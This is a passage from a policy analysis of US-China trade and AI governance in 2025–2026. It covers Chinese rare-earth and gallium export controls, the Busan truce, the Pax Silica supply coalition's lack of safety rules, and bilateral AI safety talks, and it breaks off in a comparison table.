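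The US Geological Survey estimated that a Chinese export ban on gallium and germanium could cost the US economy $3.4 billion, or roughly 0.01% of output, with about half of the loss in the semiconductor sector. The rare-earth licences that China introduced in April 2025 did more damage, because they caused shortages across the US car industry within weeks. According to a Reuters report carried by NDTV (2026), analysts believe these shortages helped bring President Trump to the negotiating table. China's leverage over chip policy therefore came partly from its ability to disrupt US car production.

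### The claim over foreign goods

On October 9, 2025, China announced a much larger package that brought every rare earth except lanthanum, cerium, praseodymium and neodymium under export control, according to Project Blue's *China's Ministry of Commerce announces enhanced export controls on rare earths*. *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) then extended the controls to companies outside China.

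Notice 61 covered certain magnets, parts containing them, and certain sputtering targets. A foreign company would need a Chinese licence to export these goods to any country except China if controlled Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value, or if the company had made them with Chinese rare-earth technology. In *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls*, White & Case interprets the technology condition as applying even to rare earths from outside China.

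Dysprosium, terbium and samarium count towards the 0.1% threshold, but neodymium does not. A $10,000 replacement motor would reach the threshold with $10 worth of dysprosium. A $200 million lithography machine would need $200,000 worth, so the rule could cover a machine's spare parts but not the machine itself. A $30,000 AI chip would need $30 worth, far more than its thin films are likely to contain.

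The notice could therefore affect AI chips mainly through the factories that make them. The ministry would in principle refuse any licence for military use. It would decide case by case on goods for making logic chips of 14 nanometres or smaller, or for AI research with potential military uses. The notice's term for "foreign" includes Taiwan, so a Japanese company would have needed Beijing's permission to sell TSMC a target made with Chinese scandium.

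CMS's *China tightens export controls on rare earths* describes Notice 61 as combining two devices also found in American law, a de minimis rule and a foreign direct product rule. A de minimis rule covers foreign goods with more than a set share of controlled content. The usual American share is 25%, though the United States sets no minimum for some chipmaking equipment. SMM's *The Scope of Rare Earth Items Subject to This Round of Controls* (2025) quotes the ministry as calling such controls "an internationally common practice".

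The Chinese claim was broader in one respect, because Notice 61 had no destination test, while the American rule for AI chips has one aimed mainly at China. A German company would therefore have needed a Chinese licence to ship a motor to ASML in the Netherlands.

The Chinese rule would also have been harder to enforce. Officials can fairly easily establish that a foundry owns an American etching machine, but they can trace a few dollars' worth of dysprosium through several suppliers only if every supplier reports honestly. The ministry therefore required each exporter to give the next recipient a declaration of the share of Chinese rare earths in the goods. If companies had complied, Beijing would have learned from their licence applications which foreign factories depended on its materials.

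Other parts of the package resembled recent American rules even more closely. BIS's Affiliates Rule, issued on September 29, extended the restrictions on blacklisted companies to subsidiaries in which they own at least 50%. Ten days later, Notice 61 applied the same test to companies on China's lists. According to ChemRadar's *China Imposes a Series of Rare Earth Export Controls*, another notice barred Chinese citizens from helping foreign rare-earth mines and refineries without a licence. In 2022, the United States had similarly barred Americans from helping advanced Chinese chip factories.

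### The Busan truce and its deadlines

Trump responded by threatening a 100% tariff and a ban on exports of critical software, as Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025) reports. He and President Xi Jinping then met in Busan, South Korea, on October 30 and agreed to a one-year truce. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule in exchange for China suspending its October restrictions, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). Notice 61's provisions on foreign-made goods never took effect because China suspended them before their December 1 start date.

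The two governments described the deal differently. According to a White House fact sheet quoted in CSIS's *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem*, the deal would bring general licences for several minerals and the "de facto removal" of all controls imposed since 2023. But China's notices suspended only the near-total ban of December 2024 and left the 2023 licence requirement for gallium in place.

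China's Ministry of Commerce set two expiry dates for the truce, though press accounts often give only one. *商务部、海关总署公告2025年第70号* (2025) suspended the October rules until November 10, 2026, and *商务部公告2025年第72号* (2025) suspended the gallium and germanium ban from November 9, 2025 until November 27, 2026. The ministry has since extended each suspension by about two months. The latest suspension for gallium and germanium runs from November 28, 2026 to January 27, 2027, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

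| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| China's rare-earth rules of October 2025, including Notice 61 | On hold until January 10, 2027 |
| China's extra 24% tariff on American goods | On hold until January 10, 2027; a 10% tariff still applies |
| US Affiliates Rule | On hold until January 10, 2027, under the extension the US Treasury announced |
| China's ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States | On hold until January 27, 2027 |
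| China's licence requirement for seven rare earths, from April 2025 | In force |
| China's ban on dual-use exports to the US military | In force |

US trade representative Jamieson Greer said Washington had first considered extending the trade truce by three to six months, while Beijing wanted a longer extension, according to Finance.ua's *США та Китай продовжили торговельне перемир'я до 2027 року* (2026). The same article quotes Wu Xinbo, a former adviser to China's foreign ministry, who was content with two months because the United States could not find other suppliers in that time.

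The April 2025 licences still restrict supply. China's exports of yttrium oxide are about two fifths of their 2023–2024 average, and the price in Europe is about 125 times the price in China, according to UA.News' *China extends rare-earth export restriction pause* (2026). The price gap gives other producers a strong incentive to enter the market, but the Australian company Lynas does not plan to make yttrium in Malaysia until 2028. UDN's *陸鬆綁稀土輸美延長兩個月* (2026) repeats an unnamed think tank's claim that rare-earth exports to the United States fell by 75% in the year after Busan. The claim may not cover every rare earth, but American officials have also complained of slow deliveries.

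### Two regulations from April 2026

During the truce, China also gave itself new powers to punish companies that obey American rules. Premier Li Qiang signed two regulations in April 2026, on April 7 and April 13 according to The Straits Times' *How China has expanded its economic toolkit during its trade truce* (2026). The first lets authorities act against foreign governments and companies that "adopt discriminatory measures" undermining China's supply chains. The second authorises countermeasures against "unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction". Penalties include expulsion from China and seizure of assets.

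Chinese state media said the second regulation could apply to the effects of foreign de minimis thresholds in export controls. Six months earlier, China had set its own threshold of 0.1% in Notice 61, which it has suspended but not repealed.

Companies can face conflicting demands from the American and Chinese governments. If a data-centre operator in Johor keeps serving a large Chinese customer without an American licence, it risks losing access to Nvidia's next chips. If it cancels the contract, Chinese officials could accuse it of discrimination. An operator with no property or staff in China can probably follow the American rules without losing much. Tokyo Electron, which sells heavily to Chinese factories and keeps engineers in them, would have a much harder choice if the MATCH Act passed.

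Michael Hart, who heads the American Chamber of Commerce in China, told Reuters that China can buy less from foreign companies with little consequence, but a foreign company that reduces its dependence on China risks an investigation. On November 30, 2026, the US government warned companies about these and other Chinese laws. Global Times' *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'* (2026) reports the ministry's reply that the laws are defensive and target no particular country.

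Chinese officials have some discretion over whom to punish, and BIS has some discretion through its licensing. A company caught between them could ask BIS for a licence to complete an existing contract, or ask Beijing to tolerate a delay. But it would have to ask before knowing how either government would use its powers.

### Chips in exchange for minerals

Washington and Beijing explicitly traded the Affiliates Rule for the rare-earth rules. *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Business Times, describes a wider, unwritten bargain in which Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions as long as Chinese minerals reached the United States.

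Some events fit this account. Trump opened H200 sales to China less than six weeks after Busan, and the Affiliates Rule has remained on hold. But he had also heard Nvidia's commercial arguments, so the mineral controls may not have been the deciding factor.

A government can also easily breach an unwritten bargain without admitting it. China used the truce to require domestic AI chips in new state-funded data centres, and told chipmakers to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers. Neither step interrupted mineral shipments. Congress never agreed to restrain itself, and the chip bills it attached to the defence bill would bind the president who made the truce.

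### What happened in November 2026

BIS issued its rule on rented chips on November 16, three days before Trump and Xi were to hold talks in Shenzhen. The rule threatened a large part of China's supply of advanced compute. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented foreign data centres would provide nearly a third of that supply by the end of 2027.

Beijing objected the next day. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesperson called the rule "long-arm jurisdiction", and Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) quotes the commerce ministry threatening countermeasures if Washington persisted. The ministry also said the rule departed from an "important consensus" between the two leaders. American officials presented the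 rule as closing loopholes, which would let them deny having imposed a new restriction.

Washington did not withdraw the rule, but on November 24, a week after the threat, China's commerce ministry extended the pause on its gallium and germanium ban. The extension was deliberate, since the ministry could have retaliated just by letting the pause expire three days later.

China may have held back from restoring its rare-earth controls because it feared losing the truce. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, says in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* (2026) that restoring them would have destroyed the truce. She also thinks Beijing saw a divided administration and wanted to keep Trump on its side against officials who favour tighter US controls. On either reading, China held back because it still wanted something from Washington,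 including a halt to further chip rules.

Beijing had another reason to wait because its two pauses end on January 10 and January 27, before the February deadline for existing data-centre operators to obtain licences. It can therefore raise the threat again before the American rule takes full effect. In VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund stresses that the renewal lasts only two months and leaves China's general licensing system intact.

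The unwritten bargain thus restrained China more than the United States that month. American dependence on Chinese minerals had helped get the Affiliates Rule suspended in 2025, but it did not prevent a chip rule that Beijing considered a serious breach. That dependence may have discouraged a harsher step, such as reinstating the Affiliates Rule, though nobody outside the two governments can show that it did.

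The restraint was also narrow. The day after the renewal, Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods. On November 30, China imposed export controls on certain advanced robots, according to The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms* (2026). China cited national security and did not publicly link the controls to the chip rule, but the robots fell outside the truce, so restricting them was less risky than restricting gallium.

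On Copeland's theory, such short extensions are a weak basis for peace, because each side can expect only two months of supplies and has good reason to use that time to look for alternatives. Trump claimed in November that the United States would catch up with China in rare earths within ten months, which seems very unlikely given the plans for yttrium.

### What neither side asked for

The published terms of the truce cover tariffs, port fees, minerals, farm purchases and company blacklists, but do not commit either country to anything on AI safety. There is no public sign that the United States asked for such a commitment in return for easing chip controls, or that China asked for one in return for minerals, though they may have raised the idea privately.

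A trade deal can cover more than trade. At Busan, Trump agreed to reduce tariffs partly in exchange for a Chinese crackdown on the illicit trade in fentanyl, a synthetic opioid. China thereby agreed to police conduct within its borders because that conduct harmed people in the United States. A duty to test AI models would have a similar purpose, although officials would find compliance harder to check than a seizure of chemicals.

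Washington had reasons to put other requests ahead of AI safety. It wanted rare earths for American car and aircraft makers, and any safety demand would have competed with that request. China could also have asked what American companies would do in return, and the United States had no federal law on testing models to offer.

Notice 61's clause on military AI governs who may receive Chinese materials and for what purpose. It would have placed no duty on a foreign laboratory that trained a dangerous civilian model. The two governments discussed AI safety in separate talks, and at Shenzhen they promised more cooperation on AI. Bloomberg's reporters expected the chip dispute to affect those talks. If it does, a safety agreement could be harder to reach.

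## Pax Silica: a supply coalition and its missing safety rules

China's mineral controls gave the United States and its partners a common reason to look for other suppliers. On December 12, 2025, six weeks after the Busan truce, the US State Department launched Pax Silica (Latin for "silicon peace"), a coalition for this purpose. It covers the AI supply chain from mines to finished models. Its members have agreed on much about supply, but on no rules for testing or limiting AI.

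### Members and obligations

Seven countries signed the founding text: the United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) is short and cautious. The signatories "encourage", "seek" and "intend", but accept no deadlines, quotas or penalties. Singapore's digital ministry called the declaration non-binding (MDDI, 2025). The United States also assured EU governments that the declaration carried no financial obligations, according to Agence Europe's *Pax Silica no new date for green light from EU27*.

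The text required little of its signatories, and membership grew quickly. Greece, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates had signed by late January 2026, and India joined in February. Finland, Norway, Sweden and the Philippines followed. In June the EU, Germany and the Netherlands signed, along with countries that play little part in chipmaking, such as Panama and Kazakhstan. *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, counts 25 signatories by August.

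The coalition's projects are mostly at an early stage. The largest is a planned 4,000-acre industrial zone in the Philippines, and the State Department has announced a $250 million fund, according to Mother Jones' *Tech Bros and the Trump administration are building an AI empire* (2026). Another project, Pax Pass, would speed trusted shipments through customs, starting in Panama, by verifying cargo and assessing its risks with AI. Focus Taiwan's *U.S. urges trusted partners to safeguard AI technologies at summit* (2026) puts the American contribution at $50 million. Bean argues in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that its tracking data could also help governments enforce export controls on AI chips, which would help prevent diversion but not unsafe use. Bean, who otherwise supports the coalition, found few tangible results after the June summit.

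### Taiwan, the Netherlands and the EU

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips but has not signed the Pax Silica declaration. It takes part as a "non-signatory participant", and in January 2026 it endorsed the declaration's principles in a joint statement with the United States, Focus Taiwan reports. When a Taiwanese reporter asked about membership, Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who created Pax Silica, requested room for "sensitive conversations", according to Focus Taiwan. Taiwan probably has this status because most signatories don't recognise it as a state.

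The Netherlands attended the launch but waited for the EU before signing, according to Bits&Chips' *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls*. Trade Minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma signed on June 24, 2026, during a trip to Washington on which he also objected to the MATCH Act. The Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance* (2026) gives economic security, AI financing and high-tech jobs as reasons for joining.

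The EU took longest to decide. Seven member states had reservations in March. Euronews (2026) reports that Paris and several other capitals asked whether joining could weaken the EU's control over its own rules, notably on exports and foreign investment. According to Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission*, the Commission answered that the declaration was not legally binding and left the EU's "regulatory autonomy" untouched. It also planned to seek confirmation that Europe would get advanced chips without any American export restrictions, which makes sense given how the AI Diffusion Rule had treated most EU members. The Commission announced its signature on June 25 in *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

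### What the three texts contain

The coalition has produced two more texts since its founding declaration. In June 2026, thirty-five countries, more than the coalition has members, signed the Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published in full. On November 15, ten members signed the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today printed in full.

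| | Supply security | Protection of technology | Testing or limits of AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration, December 2025 | Fewer "excessive dependencies", more reliable suppliers, joint work against dumping | Cooperation in enforcing each member's own policies against "undue access, influence, or control" | None |
| AI Opportunity statement, June 2026 | Joint work on energy, minerals, skilled workers and chips | No specific measure, only a general preference for "trusted" technology | None; support for "pro-innovation regulation" |
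| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | Diversified supply, coordination against coercion and disruption, protection of ports, power and networks | Shared definition of sensitive technologies, and a pledge to safeguard them together | None |

The word "safety" doesn't appear in any of the three texts, and none of them requires tests under another name. The closest phrase in the first declaration is that "trustworthy systems are essential to safeguarding our mutual security and prosperity", but the signatories didn't define a trustworthy system or agree on how to recognise one.

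The declaration lists "frontier foundation models", the most capable general-purpose AI systems, as an area for partnership alongside semiconductors and minerals, so a narrow focus on hardware cannot explain why it omits safety rules. The drafters treated these models as products whose supply the members should secure.

The signatories of the AI Opportunity statement want a regulatory environment that lets start-ups and other builders "test, deploy, and scale" AI, so testing appears there as something developers should be free to do. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises the statement as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation, but the wording is milder. The statement names no law to repeal, and a government could sign it and keep strict rules by arguing that they promote trust.

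The San Francisco Declaration comes closest to covering dangerous uses of AI. Its definition of sensitive technologies includes software and knowledge whose "unauthorized transfer or misuse" could seriously threaten the members' economic or national security. A model's weights could fit that definition, and using a model to attack a power grid would surely be misuse. But the members promise only to safeguard such technologies. A laboratory could comply by securing its weights, without checking whether the model helps its customers build weapons.

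This gap predates Pax Silica. In *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, Kraus (2025) found that the G7's statement on AI that year did not contain the word "safety" either.

The promises about supply are also weaker than they look. In the first declaration, members promised to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" for the full range of AI technology. In March 2026, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) contrasted this promise with the Diffusion Rule and noted that it did not yet carry a licensing requirement. But on November 16, the day after Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration, BIS released the rule that requires a licence to export advanced chips to Singapore. The rule could also disrupt chip designers in Israel, another founding member.

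### The group on "SI security and resilience"

"SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's official term for AI. Some signatories evidently disliked the term, because a footnote to the San Francisco Declaration explains that for some participants it "refers to 'artificial intelligence'".

The signed text commits the ten countries to setting up working groups but does not name the groups. The accompanying announcement proposes five, covering pro-innovation policy frameworks, the adoption of SI in key sectors, supply chain cooperation, "safe harbors and supply chain security hubs", and SI security and resilience. Only the last sounds as if it might deal with dangerous models, and the announcement gives no details beyond its name.

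WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026), from the Emirati state news agency, describes discussions at the meeting where the countries signed. One, with the president of the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, was about "end-to-end security for superintelligence models". Another, with executives of the tunnelling firm The Boring Company, was about protecting infrastructure from attack. Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* says the working groups' task is to protect critical technologies and infrastructure, and describes preventing leaks of sensitive knowledge as a central aim of the initiative. The group will therefore probably work on keeping hackers out of models and data centres.

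That work would help safety somewhat, because a thief who copies a model's weights can remove its safeguards. It would not cover harm done by the model's owner or lawful users, or by a model acting in ways its developer did not intend.

The group's name is broad enough to cover more, and Britain, one of the ten signatories, could propose adding tests like those of its AI Security Institute to the agenda. The participants discussed what the groups might deliver within six months, so this group's direction may be clearer by about May 2027. The group on pro-innovation policy is more likely to discuss regulation, and its name suggests that it will favour lighter rules.

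### Helberg's case for opportunity

The National reports that Helberg told the June summit that governments "should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction". He expects private investment and innovation to bring broad prosperity, and he sees dependence on a hostile supplier as the greater threat. He told Congress that the defining question is "who will control the industrial foundations that make AI possible", according to New India Abroad's *US pushes Pax Silica in AI era pivot*. When India joined, he described the coalition as a refusal of "weaponised dependency", Lokmat Times reports in *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency*. Farrell and Newman developed that idea largely from examples of American power.

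He also opposes "digital sovereignty", which the UN's Global Digital Compact emphasises, because he thinks it leads countries to duplicate one another's investments. His alternative is "innovation sovereignty", and his examples are Israel, Singapore and the UAE, which built successful technology sectors with American technology (Brussels Report, *EU joins US-led Pax Silica initiative*, 2026).

The argument has some force for most of the members. Few of them train frontier models, and they want chips, data centres and investment from Washington. If the United States offered them mainly obligations, some could buy more from China. Carnegie observed that even the UAE, a close American partner, was working with China on AI capacity. A coalition that lost such members would have less influence over how anyone uses AI.

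Helberg told the summit that the administration views the danger of AI "in a practical way", as threats to cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. He said the administration had carefully managed the release of the most advanced models so that partners would not be attacked.

In practice, that care meant restricting access. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department made Anthropic disable two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States. To comply, Anthropic suspended both models entirely for several weeks. OpenAI also had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Fortune (2026) describes the administration as acting with "few rules or transparency". A bank in Tokyo or London could therefore lose a model it relied on in the same month that the summit celebrated AI opportunity.

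The administration thus accepts that some models need limits before release, at least for cyber risks, but it sets those limits alone. Partners that want steady access would benefit from a common standard, because they would know in advance which test results lead to a restriction and what a developer must do to have it lifted.

### The leverage the coalition doesn't use

Caixin Global's *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI* (2026) describes Pax Silica as coordinating hardware chokepoints among the members that hold them. Its members hold nearly every chokepoint in chipmaking outside Taiwan. With Taiwan's cooperation, they could restrict large sales of AI chips to buyers who test their models and let someone check the results. The Chips for Peace proposal builds on a similar idea. Pax Silica asks its members for no safety standard, so it gives up a chance to make one a condition of supply.

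Such a standard would matter even if China rejected it. American companies own most of the world's AI compute, so rules covering only the coalition's members would apply to most of the computing power that could train a dangerous model. The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* argues, in response to a different proposal, that if the risks are grave enough, governance can't stop at the edge of one coalition. This objection has some force because Chinese companies have enough chips to train very large models, but it is a weak reason to have no standard when the coalition could adopt one first and extend it later.

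A harder problem is that most of the burden would fall on American companies, so the US government would have to impose rules on its own industry first. It has shown no wish to do so. A White House adviser said the United States "totally" rejects global AI governance, according to a New India Abroad headline.

The other members have leverage over Washington too. Nvidia can't get its chips made without Dutch machines and Korean memory, so the Netherlands and South Korea could in principle ask Washington to adopt testing rules in return for closer cooperation on exports. There is no public sign that they have. The EU has the most developed AI law of any member, but its conditions for joining concerned access to chips and freedom to keep its own rules.

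The coalition also has less leverage to give up than the list of chokepoints suggests. A company and its government control each chokepoint, and Pax Silica cannot order them to withhold anything. If the Dutch government resists American demands to deny lithography machines to China, a rival of both, it would be very unlikely to let a coalition vote on sales to friendly countries.

### Why states with different AI laws can join

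The members' AI laws differ widely, but this hardly matters for the problems Pax Silica addresses. If China stops exporting gallium, factories in Germany and Texas both need another supplier, whatever duties their governments place on AI developers. Chip design theft also harms the owner, whatever the country's AI laws.

The members don't even have to align their enforcement policies. In the founding declaration they promise to cooperate on enforcing "our respective policies", so each government decides what to protect and how. Negotiators may have softened the language on China for similar reasons. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* printed a version that refers to "countries or entities of concern" and "state-backed overcapacity", but the official text contains neither phrase. If that version was an earlier draft, removing those phrases would have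 made signing easier for countries that trade heavily with China.

A shared testing rule would require much more. Members would have to agree on which models are powerful enough to need tests, which results are unacceptable, and whether one country's inspectors may examine another's laboratories. They would also have to accept costs for their own companies to prevent harm that might occur elsewhere, and fear of shortages does little to help with any of this.

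On Keohane's view of institutions, a forum that members set up for supply could later take on safety. Officials could begin that work in the existing working groups. But the terms on which members joined would make this difficult. The Commission won the consent of EU governments partly by assuring them that Pax Silica would not affect the EU's power to regulate. A binding safety standard would require the Commission to revisit that assurance, even if the standard closely resembled the EU's own law.

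## US-China AI safety talks held apart from chips

China is outside Pax Silica, so even if the coalition's members wanted common safety rules, they would have to reach China some other way. The United States and China discuss the dangers of AI in separate talks, which began in Geneva in May 2024. They have since agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents and, by the American account, to keep humans involved in military decisions. They have not announced any way to check either promise, and Washington has mostly kept its chip controls out of the discussion.

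### Geneva and the two years after it

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to hold the talks when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, and their envoys met behind closed doors six months later. According to Keaten and Chan's Associated Press report, *In first AI dialogue, US cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China*, the US National Security Council said afterwards that its officials had raised "the misuse of AI" by China and others. Beijing said its representatives had rebuked Washington over "restrictions and pressure" aimed at holding back China's AI industry.

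Both sides otherwise described the meeting politely, the Americans as "candid and constructive" and the Chinese as "in-depth, professional, and constructive", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. They announced no commitments. A year later, Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, reviewed the talks in *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) and judged the outcomes modest.

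In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed at a meeting in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the statement. It covers only that decision and required little of them, since neither had announced any plan to let a computer make it. The AI talks did not resume until 2026, under Trump.

### The incident channel

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and the two governments described the result differently. Lawder reported for Reuters on May 14 that they would set up a protocol of best practices to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models. China's foreign ministry promised less, saying that the leaders had held constructive exchanges on AI and agreed to start a dialogue between the two governments (Zhu, 2026, *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*). Both governments did worry about terrorists and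 criminal gangs (South China Morning Post, 2026, *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*). Four months later they had still signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*).

Xi came to Washington in September. Earlier that week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, and the United States proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. China's commerce ministry then announced that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) in Fortune. The ministry was evidently not counting the earlier talks in Geneva.

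A White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November, and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's foreign ministry confirmed the channel in a one-page statement, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The channel is the best documented of the 2026 agreements because both governments have confirmed it.

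The dialogue still has almost no defined content. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither side had specified which incidents would trigger a call or what the caller would have to disclose. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, had urged the two governments to talk seriously about the risk of humans losing control of the most advanced models. "Incidents" could include such a loss of control, but it could also mean only cyberattacks by criminals.

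The leaders seemed to want different things from the dialogue. On the morning of the summit, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China did too. Hours later, standing beside him, Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". Stan (2026) reported in *‘Always under human control’* that China's account of the talks also included a proposal to jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI.

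Bessent described a more ambitious programme on November 10, when he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the closest the talks have come to covering the safety testing of models. But he was describing what he expected from a future meeting, and exchanging practices would not oblige anyone to follow them.

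### Military decisions and "joint guardrails"

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, and the next day Bessent announced on CNBC that they had reached an agreement on military AI. He described the agreement in three ways during the interview, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that neither country should launch a major operation without human involvement.

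These wordings set different rules. If an officer orders a large drone attack and the drones then choose their own targets, the attack would satisfy the last wording because a human launched it. It would probably break the first, because software made military decisions with no human involved. "Involved" is also vague, since an officer who approves a list of targets in ten seconds is involved in some sense.

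China has not published the same commitment. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more communication on AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but it doesn't mention military decisions. The White House had not released its own account by November 20. The evidence for the agreement is thus an interview with one American official, whereas both governments had endorsed the narrower nuclear pledge of 2024. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the agreement would work or who would monitor compliance.

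Trump also told reporters that day that he and Xi had agreed to set up "joint guardrails", explaining that super intelligence "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. A day earlier he had told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He may see a deal between two presidents as different from a global rule, which would leave room for a bilateral standard but not for one that Britain or Malaysia could join.

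### How far apart the chips really were

American officials consistently played down chips. During the Beijing summit, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said export controls were "not a major topic of discussion", according to researchers at Fudan University. Trump at first said the subject "didn't come up", then added that China had chosen not to approve purchases of the H200 because it wanted to develop its own chips. Nvidia's Jensen Huang attended that summit and the one in September. Roytburg lists looser chip controls among Xi's top requests in Washington, so the subject was on at least China's agenda for the wider visit.

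BIS's rule on rented chips took effect in November, on the day Trump and Xi met. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* observed that neither Trump's opening remarks nor China's account of the meeting mentioned chips. Xi did say that the two countries should prevent escalation and manage differences they could not yet resolve, which Bloomberg's reporters took as a veiled reference to the new measures.

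Washington had also timed its chip policy around the visit. CNA reports that Trump had put off tougher limits, and on the day BIS issued the rule he told reporters, "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there." He evidently thought that tougher chip limits could spoil the visit.

Keeping the safety talks apart from chips is harder still because the same people handle both. Bessent proposed the incident channel and speaks for the AI dialogue. His department also helped draft the latest chip controls, the November rule, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. In the interview about military AI, he said that remote access to chips "has been curtailed" and that American laboratories had to stay ahead to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models.

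### Bessent's claim about the American lead

In May, Bessent told CNBC that it was "of utmost importance" for the United States to stay ahead in AI and that its lead was why Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails. He described the Chinese as "substantially behind us" and doubted that they would hold the same discussions if they had such a lead, according to The Sun Daily's *US and China discuss AI guardrails in Beijing talks* (2026).

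Bessent didn't explain the mechanism, but a plausible one is that a government facing foreign models it can't match wants warning of accidents and some limit on how others use those models. The timing in May fits this explanation, because Anthropic's Mythos model had just exposed serious weaknesses in widely used software, and China had reason to worry about what else an American laboratory could find. If Bessent is right, Chinese interest in talks should grow when the gap with American models looks wide and fade as Chinese developers catch up. New chip controls also should not drive China away, since they help preserve the gap.

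Some supporters of chip controls also treat them as leverage. Leverage normally means offering to relax pressure in return for something, and Washington has not publicly offered to do so for the sake of AI safety. As long as officials keep the controls off the agenda, the controls can affect the AI talks only indirectly, by widening the US lead.

### The claim that controls destroy trust

Critics of the controls expect the opposite effect. They argue that the restrictions convince Beijing that American concern about safety is a cover for holding back China's economy and armed forces. If they are right, new controls should lead China to cancel meetings, spend them protesting, or refuse any commitment that would expose its industry to inspection. China would also have a motive to build its own forums.

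Some of this has happened. Beijing used the Geneva meeting to protest, and in July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council in September that measures taken "in the name of safety must not become instruments of denial of technology". The statement matches the critics' claim almost word for word, although it came from a partner of China rather than a Chinese official.

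Chinese scholars put it more mildly. *China-U.S. Cooperation After Resuming Intergovernmental Dialogue on AI* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), lists "expanding controls" and weak mutual trust among the conditions the dialogue has to survive. Another CISS text warns that strategic competition could overshadow the dialogue unless both governments align their policies with their stated aims. It also faults Beijing for not publishing a clear agenda, which leaves the United States to propose most of the topics. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, called for concrete American steps after the November rule, but he presented the rule as a problem for the relationship in general. None of these scholars says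 that China should withhold safety cooperation until the controls are lifted.

Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research told CNA that AI safety talks had probably become less likely because the Nvidia scandal, and the fight it exposed within the Trump administration, had left the Chinese unsure "who they can talk to". This is also a problem of trust, but lifting the controls would not solve it.

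### Why the sequence of events fits both

Chip policy and the AI talks have crossed often enough to compare the two claims.

| What happened | If the American lead draws China in | If controls destroy trust |
|---|---|---|
| BIS tightened its chip rule in October 2023, and the leaders agreed to AI talks a month later | China wanted talks more as it fell further behind | China came, and protested |
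| The talks lapsed between Geneva and May 2026 | Hard to explain, because the United States led throughout | Beijing saw little point in continuing |
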